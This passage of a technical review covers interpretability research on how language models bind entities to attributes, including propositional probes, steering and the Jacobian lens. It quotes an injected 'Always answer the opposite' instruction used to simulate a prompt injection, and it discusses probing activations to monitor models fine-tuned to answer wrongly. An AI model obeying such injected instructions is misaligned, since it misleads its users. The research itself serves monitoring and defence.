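The kind of binding was consistent across runs. All four text-only models, which started from different random weights, learned positional binding, though in different layers. The image training paired each of these four models with each of three image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into vectors, giving 12 runs. One run failed to train properly, and the other 11 produced symbolic binding. Which of the two symbolic versions a model learned depended on both the encoder and the starting weights.

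The improvement from 37.2 to 69.5 percent overstates the effect of images. Before they saw any images, the image-trained models had trained on text with filler, so 57.5 percent is a better starting point. They had also practised a simpler text task, naming the shape that goes with a colour. This directly teaches the link that symbolic binding needs, so a text-only model with the same practice would be a fairer comparison.

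Buzeta and colleagues suggest that images discourage positional binding because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, but other models do use position to bind objects in images. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Qwen2-VL-7B had to name the colour of a given shape, which does not require position. Swapping the part of two objects' attention keys that encodes position made the model give the other object's colour, with a success rate of 93 to 99 percent in the relevant layers. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found that five vision-language models rely on the order of objects in a picture, and that this information comes mainly from the image encoder. Their questions identified an object by its position relative to another, so the models needed position to answer. An object's location can identify it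 wherever it is, so the lack of a fixed order in images may not be what changes binding in text.

### The same comparison in pretrained models

Buzeta and colleagues also compared three generations of Qwen models with their vision-language versions. They divided the strength of symbolic binding by that of positional binding in the layer where patching had the most effect:

| Generation | Text model | Vision-language model |
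|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.819 | 2.463 |

The ratio rises in every pair, but only slightly in the first two. It is already above 1 in all three text models, so they rely more on symbolic than on positional binding even without images. Unlike the small model, which switches from one kind of binding to the other, the large models only shift further toward symbolic binding. The cause is also less certain, because the two versions of a Qwen model can differ in other parts of their training besides the images.

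### From small models to large ones

Small models trained on one task show what a transformer can learn, but pretrained models may work differently. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) gave 13 pretrained models chains of assignments much like those of Wu and colleagues. With three chains in each program, the models could follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines with at least 80 percent accuracy. Qwen3-8B fell from 83.5 percent on three lines to 41.5 percent on five, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three possible answers. The 37.8-million-parameter model does far better because it was trained only on such chains.

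Qwen3-8B also uses a different route. The value at the start of the chain stays at its own token until about layer 32 of 36. Before that, the model determines only which value it needs, and it copies the word in the last few layers. This is closer to a lookback than to the small model's method of passing the number from line to line.

However, the large models can do more than their answers suggest. Jin and colleagues trained a small LoRA edit at one layer of Qwen3-8B and left the original weights unchanged. Accuracy on 24-line chains, with two chains in each program, rose from 15.5 to 99 percent. The edit acts on each token separately, so the model's existing attention heads must carry the information between lines. With the edit, each line passes on which chain it belongs to. Small transformers that Jin and colleagues trained from scratch on such programs developed a similar relay. Fine-tuning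 likewise strengthened an existing circuit in Llama-7B.

This hidden ability grows during ordinary pretraining. Jin and colleagues trained the same kind of edit on earlier versions of OLMo-3-7B. The edited model could follow about 1.5 lines after 21 billion tokens of pretraining, 10 after 84 billion and 24 after 336 billion. Without the edit, all three versions followed fewer than two lines. Tests of a pretrained model's answers could therefore miss a phase that shows clearly in a small model's accuracy.

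Pythia models show a similar gap between what their activations contain and what they answer. In Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a probe's accuracy at reading the right state rose from 26 to 97 percent over pretraining, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61 percent. Pythia-410M showed no clear rise, although it is more than ten times the size of the model that Wu and colleagues trained. Binding IDs also become more reliable in larger pretrained models, but the size a model needs evidently depends on how much of its training requires binding. Only one token in each of Wu and colleagues' 16-line programs tests binding, yet that was enough for a small model with no other task to learn. A model trained on ordinary text has to learn many other things. The mix of text also matters, since further training on code improves how some models track changing states.

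## Can bindings be read from a model's activations and repaired?

A model's activations can contain the right binding even when its answer is wrong, so reading the activations may reveal more than asking the model. If a text says that Bob lives in Thailand, the aim is to recover that fact from the activations even if the model answers with another country. This could expose a wrong answer and perhaps help correct it.

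### Reading out whole statements

Feng and colleagues developed propositional probes for this purpose and tested them on Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Each of their texts describes two people and gives each one a country, a favourite food and an occupation. With 60 names and 71 states to choose from, there are 4,260 possible statements. The method avoids training a probe for each one by finding the words first and then matching them:

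1. Four simple probes check every token, one each for names, countries, foods and occupations. Each probe either identifies a word of its kind or finds none.
2. For every country, food or occupation, the method picks the name whose activations hold the most similar binding information.
3. The kind of word determines the relation. If the word is a country, for example, the statement is that the person lives there.

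The third step is a shortcut that works only because each kind of word can relate to a person in just one way. The method couldn't distinguish the country where Alice lives from the country where she was born.

The second step requires finding the part of the activations that holds the binding ID. Training a probe is one way to find it, but the probe might pick up a structure that the model doesn't use. This happened in *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, where jackransome trained probes on ordering IDs in a lookback. One set of probes found a clear geometric structure, but interventions showed that it had no causal role.

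Feng and colleagues instead measured how the model's answers respond to changes in its activations. They started with a text that contains two name-country pairs and moved the pairs' IDs to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess who lives where. Then they considered adding a small vector **x** to the first name and subtracting it from the second, and doing the same with a vector **y** at the two countries. Let *F* be the average probability of the right answer. Changing only the names has no effect, because the countries still share an ID, and the same is true of changing only the countries. For small changes, this leaves

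$$F(\mathbf x,\mathbf y)\approx\tfrac12+\mathbf x^{\top}H\,\mathbf y,\qquad H=\nabla_{\mathbf x}\nabla_{\mathbf y}F(0,0).$$

The matrix *H* shows which changes at the names match which changes at the countries. For example, suppose the activations have two dimensions and *H* has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. If **x** and **y** are both (0.3, 0), *F* rises to 0.68. Reversing **y** lowers *F* to 0.32. Changes in the second dimension don't affect *F*, so that dimension plays no part in binding.

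In Tulu, the 50 most important of *H*'s 5,120 directions were enough to exchange the bindings of two people. Feng and colleagues computed *H* from texts with two people, but these directions also worked in texts with three. A subspace they trained directly to exchange two bindings failed on the second and third person.

### How accurate are the readouts?

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. They compared the probes with the model's own answers to questions about each text. In the table, the first number is the share of texts with all six statements right. The second is the average overlap between the recovered and true statements, calculated as the number of statements in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Five right statements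 and one wrong one score 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Story | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 0.40 / 0.78 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 0.07 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Story, told to answer the opposite | 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish story, told to answer the opposite | 0.06 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.76 |
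| Spanish story, trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.68 |

Many of the probes' errors on stories come from identifying the words rather than matching them. If the four word probes made errors independently, they would find all the right words in about 68 percent of the English stories and 35 percent of the Spanish ones. The matching step is still essential, because when Feng and colleagues replaced the binding directions with random ones, the probes got no template text completely right.

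The last four rows test whether the readout still matches the text when the model's answers don't. In three of them, the text begins with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" to simulate a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in the model's input. This ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. For the last row, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The probes still recovered most of the statements, but they got all six right in only 9 percent of texts, compared with 26 percent before the fine-tuning.

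These are favourable cases for the probes, because a model can follow an order to answer wrongly without changing how it represents the story. Gender bias is a harder test. Feng and colleagues used texts that state the gender of people in stereotypically male or female occupations, and compared the model's answers with the genders that the binding directions linked to each occupation. The probes were less biased than the answers, but they also did worse when the text contradicted the stereotype. Bias therefore seems to affect both the binding and the answer, and reading out the binding cannot correct errors in the binding itself.

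Order of mention also affects the probes' output. Some texts introduced two friends, Alice and Bob, and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probes got both countries right in 44 percent of these texts. Random matching would get both right in 25 percent, and matching by order alone would get both right in none. Most errors assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different country for each person raised accuracy to 76 percent, so the directions hold information about the real binding as well as the order. With three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third, so the method is not yet suitable for longer texts.

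### How often is the right binding readable after an error?

Feng and colleagues caused most of the wrong answers they studied. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked at errors that models make without such interference. They gave 16 models lists that pair eight entities with one-word tasks, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one entity. They then trained a probe on one third of the trials to read the right task from the model's activations at the end of the question, chose the layer on another third and reported results on the rest.

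In the fourteen models that made enough errors to measure, the probe found the right task after 32 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing among the eight tasks. The rate ranged from 8 percent in Pythia-410M to 65 percent in OPT-1.3B. Pythia-1.4B, in which Ravulapalli and Chadha had earlier found the right task after most errors, was near the top at 64 percent. In a typical model, the probe also picks the wrong task after most errors. In those cases, either the model has lost the binding or its activations hold it in a form the probe can't read.

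To check whether the probe was just picking a recent or prominent word from the list, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list the same and asked about all eight entities in turn. About half the time, the probe's reading followed the question, so it does use information about the particular entity.

### Detecting the errors

A probe's confidence alone doesn't show whether the model's answer is right, because the probe can be confident about a different answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore made the score positive when the probe agrees with the model and negative when it disagrees, so a probe that is 90 percent confident scores either 0.9 or −0.9.

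They measured detection by the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score. On this measure, the signed score was 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest-scoring tasks. The probe's unsigned confidence was only 0.003 higher. The entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers, did almost as well as the signed score, with a difference of 0.025 and a 95 percent interval from −0.025 to 0.078. Since entropy needs no probe and no access to activations, there is little practical reason to use the signed score if the only aim is to flag errors.

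### Steering the model to the decoded answer

Unlike entropy, the probe also suggests what the right answer might be. Ravulapalli and colleagues used this to edit the vector at the end of the question:

$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h+\alpha\lVert\mathbf h\rVert\,\frac{\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{probe}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{model}}}{\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{probe}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{model}}\rVert}.$$

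Each **μ** is the average vector for texts in which a given task is the right answer. The edit moves the vector away from the average for the model's answer and towards the average for the probe's answer. If the two answers agree, the edit does nothing. The lists in this test had six pairs and 256 tokens of filler, and α was 0.5. The last column of the table shows the results of steering towards the true answer instead of the probe's, which gives an upper limit for the method.

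| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Right answers kept | Errors corrected with true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
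| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length corrected between 2 and 18 percent of errors, so the direction of the edit matters. When the reading is wrong, the edit can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as happened to about a third of the right answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

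Using the probe's answer directly would be simpler than steering the model. Where steering towards the true answer nearly always works, the two methods should perform about equally well. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence that steering along these directions changes the model's output than as a way to get better answers.

It's also doubtful that the edit repairs a binding. The averages are for answer words at the end of the question, so the edit may just insert the word the model should have retrieved. A more direct test would be to change the pointer that selects the right pair and let the model retrieve the word itself.

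Ravulapalli and colleagues tried a repair that does rely on the model's own retrieval. They repeated the decoded pair in the prompt, just before the question. This raised accuracy by 20 points on average across six models, while inserting a wrong pair in the same format lowered it by 10. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which steering barely helped, improved from 28 to 69 percent, but OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, already at 94 percent, lost 5 points. The steering and repetition tests used lists of different lengths and read the activations at different layers, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can sometimes use a repeated statement when editing a single vector has little effect.

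Neither repair can work if the probe can't read the binding. When a later instruction replaced an entity's task, the probe did little better than guessing on the cases Pythia-1.4B got wrong. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that no layer of Llama-3.1-70B holds a consistent record of all the boxes at the final token.

Cui and colleagues corrected binding errors in vision-language models by strengthening information about the order of objects. They trained probes to recognise an object's position from image tokens, then added the probes' directions to every image token in photographs of everyday scenes. Accuracy on questions such as whether one object is to the left of another rose from 53 to 72 percent in Gemma-3-4b and from 60 to 82 percent in Qwen2-VL-2B. The edit corrected 40 and 54 percent of the two models' errors, compared with 10 and 13 percent for random directions. These figures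 are optimistic because the researchers chose the strength of the edit separately for each question, but the gains persisted when they chose it on other examples. It isn't obvious why the method works, since adding the same directions to every token adds no information about which object is where. The edit also lowered accuracy by up to 5 points on seven benchmarks that don't concern spatial relations.

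### Does the J-lens show who does what?

Propositional probes can find only the words and relations that researchers choose in advance. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is more general. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to list the words that a model's activations dispose it to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they computed how a small change to the residual stream at one token affects the last layer at that token and later ones, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

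$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial\mathbf r_{t'}^{(\text{final})}}{\partial\mathbf r_t^{(\ell)}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the last layer's vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space consists of all sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations but strongly affects what a model reports. In one experiment, the model was prompted to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping in the J-space part of another item's vector brought that item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping in the rest of the vector did so in 5 percent.

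Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space binds its words together. This matters for monitoring, because a list containing "model", "user" and "deceive" doesn't show who plans to deceive whom. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested it with sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor". They varied the grammar so that neither word order nor the passive voice could reveal who did the treating. Then they trained probes to identify each person's role from different parts of the vector at the end of the sentence, where guessing would be right half the time:

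| Part of the vector | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The J-space holds almost no readable information about roles, while the rest of the vector holds nearly all of it. More flexible probes didn't change this. The J-space's small deficit relative to the random subspace is less meaningful, because the random subspace uses the same directions for every sentence. The J-space part uses a new selection of directions each time, which may make it harder for a probe to read.

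The high scores in the first two rows also come from probes trained on other sentences with the same pair of people. When Dawlah and colleagues tested the probes on a new pair, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance, even for the whole vector. At the person's own token, accuracy was about 60 percent for the whole vector and 51 to 52 percent for the J-space. These results therefore give little evidence of a general marker for "the one who acts".

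### Steering the answer without changing the role

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change roles by pushing activations along a direction fitted to each person. In one example, the question is who treated someone. The model's log-odds for "doctor" over "lawyer" average 8.6 when the doctor did the treating and −1.7 when the lawyer did, a gap of 10.3. An edit that gives the doctor the active role should narrow this gap, because it should raise the log-odds more when the doctor doesn't already have that role. An edit that only makes "doctor" a more likely answer would raise both numbers equally and leave the gap unchanged.

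The pushes changed the answers. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing in one direction raised the log-odds by 0.94 and pushing in the other lowered them by 0.99, while a random push had almost no effect. But the pushes didn't narrow the gap, and directions for people who weren't in the sentence affected the gap just as much. The larger Gemma model showed the same pattern, and Qwen didn't even show the effect on answers.

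This null result may have occurred because edits at a single layer were too weak to change a role. As a check, the researchers exchanged the J-lens directions for two people, which should have made the model name the other person. That person's probability changed by less than half a percentage point in all three models.

When Dawlah and colleagues erased the ten most active J-space directions at the person's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the model's accuracy on roles fell from 99 to 74 percent. It still got 92 percent on the control task, which was to match people with professional cues, and erasing random directions caused almost no damage specific to binding. The result held for three versions of the lens. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on roles fell from 88 to 74 percent, but accuracy on the control task fell too, so the cause is unclear. Qwen showed no damage specific to binding. The J-space can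 therefore matter for binding in some models even though probes can't read the roles from it.

### Why binding can lie outside the J-space

A vector can hold a binding that the J-lens misses. Suppose the J-lens directions for "doctor" and "lawyer" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the third coordinate is 1 if the doctor acts and −1 if the lawyer does. A sentence that mentions both then has the vector (1, 1, 1) or (1, 1, −1), depending on who acts. The J-space part is (1, 1, 0) in both cases, so only the third coordinate distinguishes them.

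Such a gap is likely because the J-lens averages over many unrelated prompts to find directions that consistently favour particular words. A binding ID isn't tied to a particular word. The ID for the second pair might lead to "Thailand" in one text and "coffee" in another, so its effects on individual words should largely cancel out in the average. Feng and colleagues instead measured how a direction affects whether the model matches the right name and country, which doesn't depend on any particular word.

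Bogdan and Lindsey's slots may be a related case, since the model they studied used the record of the current character to answer direct questions, but not the copy stored with the next character. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the difference between information inside and outside the J-space. The comparison is indirect because the studies used different models and kinds of binding. Computing the J-lens directions and the binding subspace in one model would show how much they overlap.
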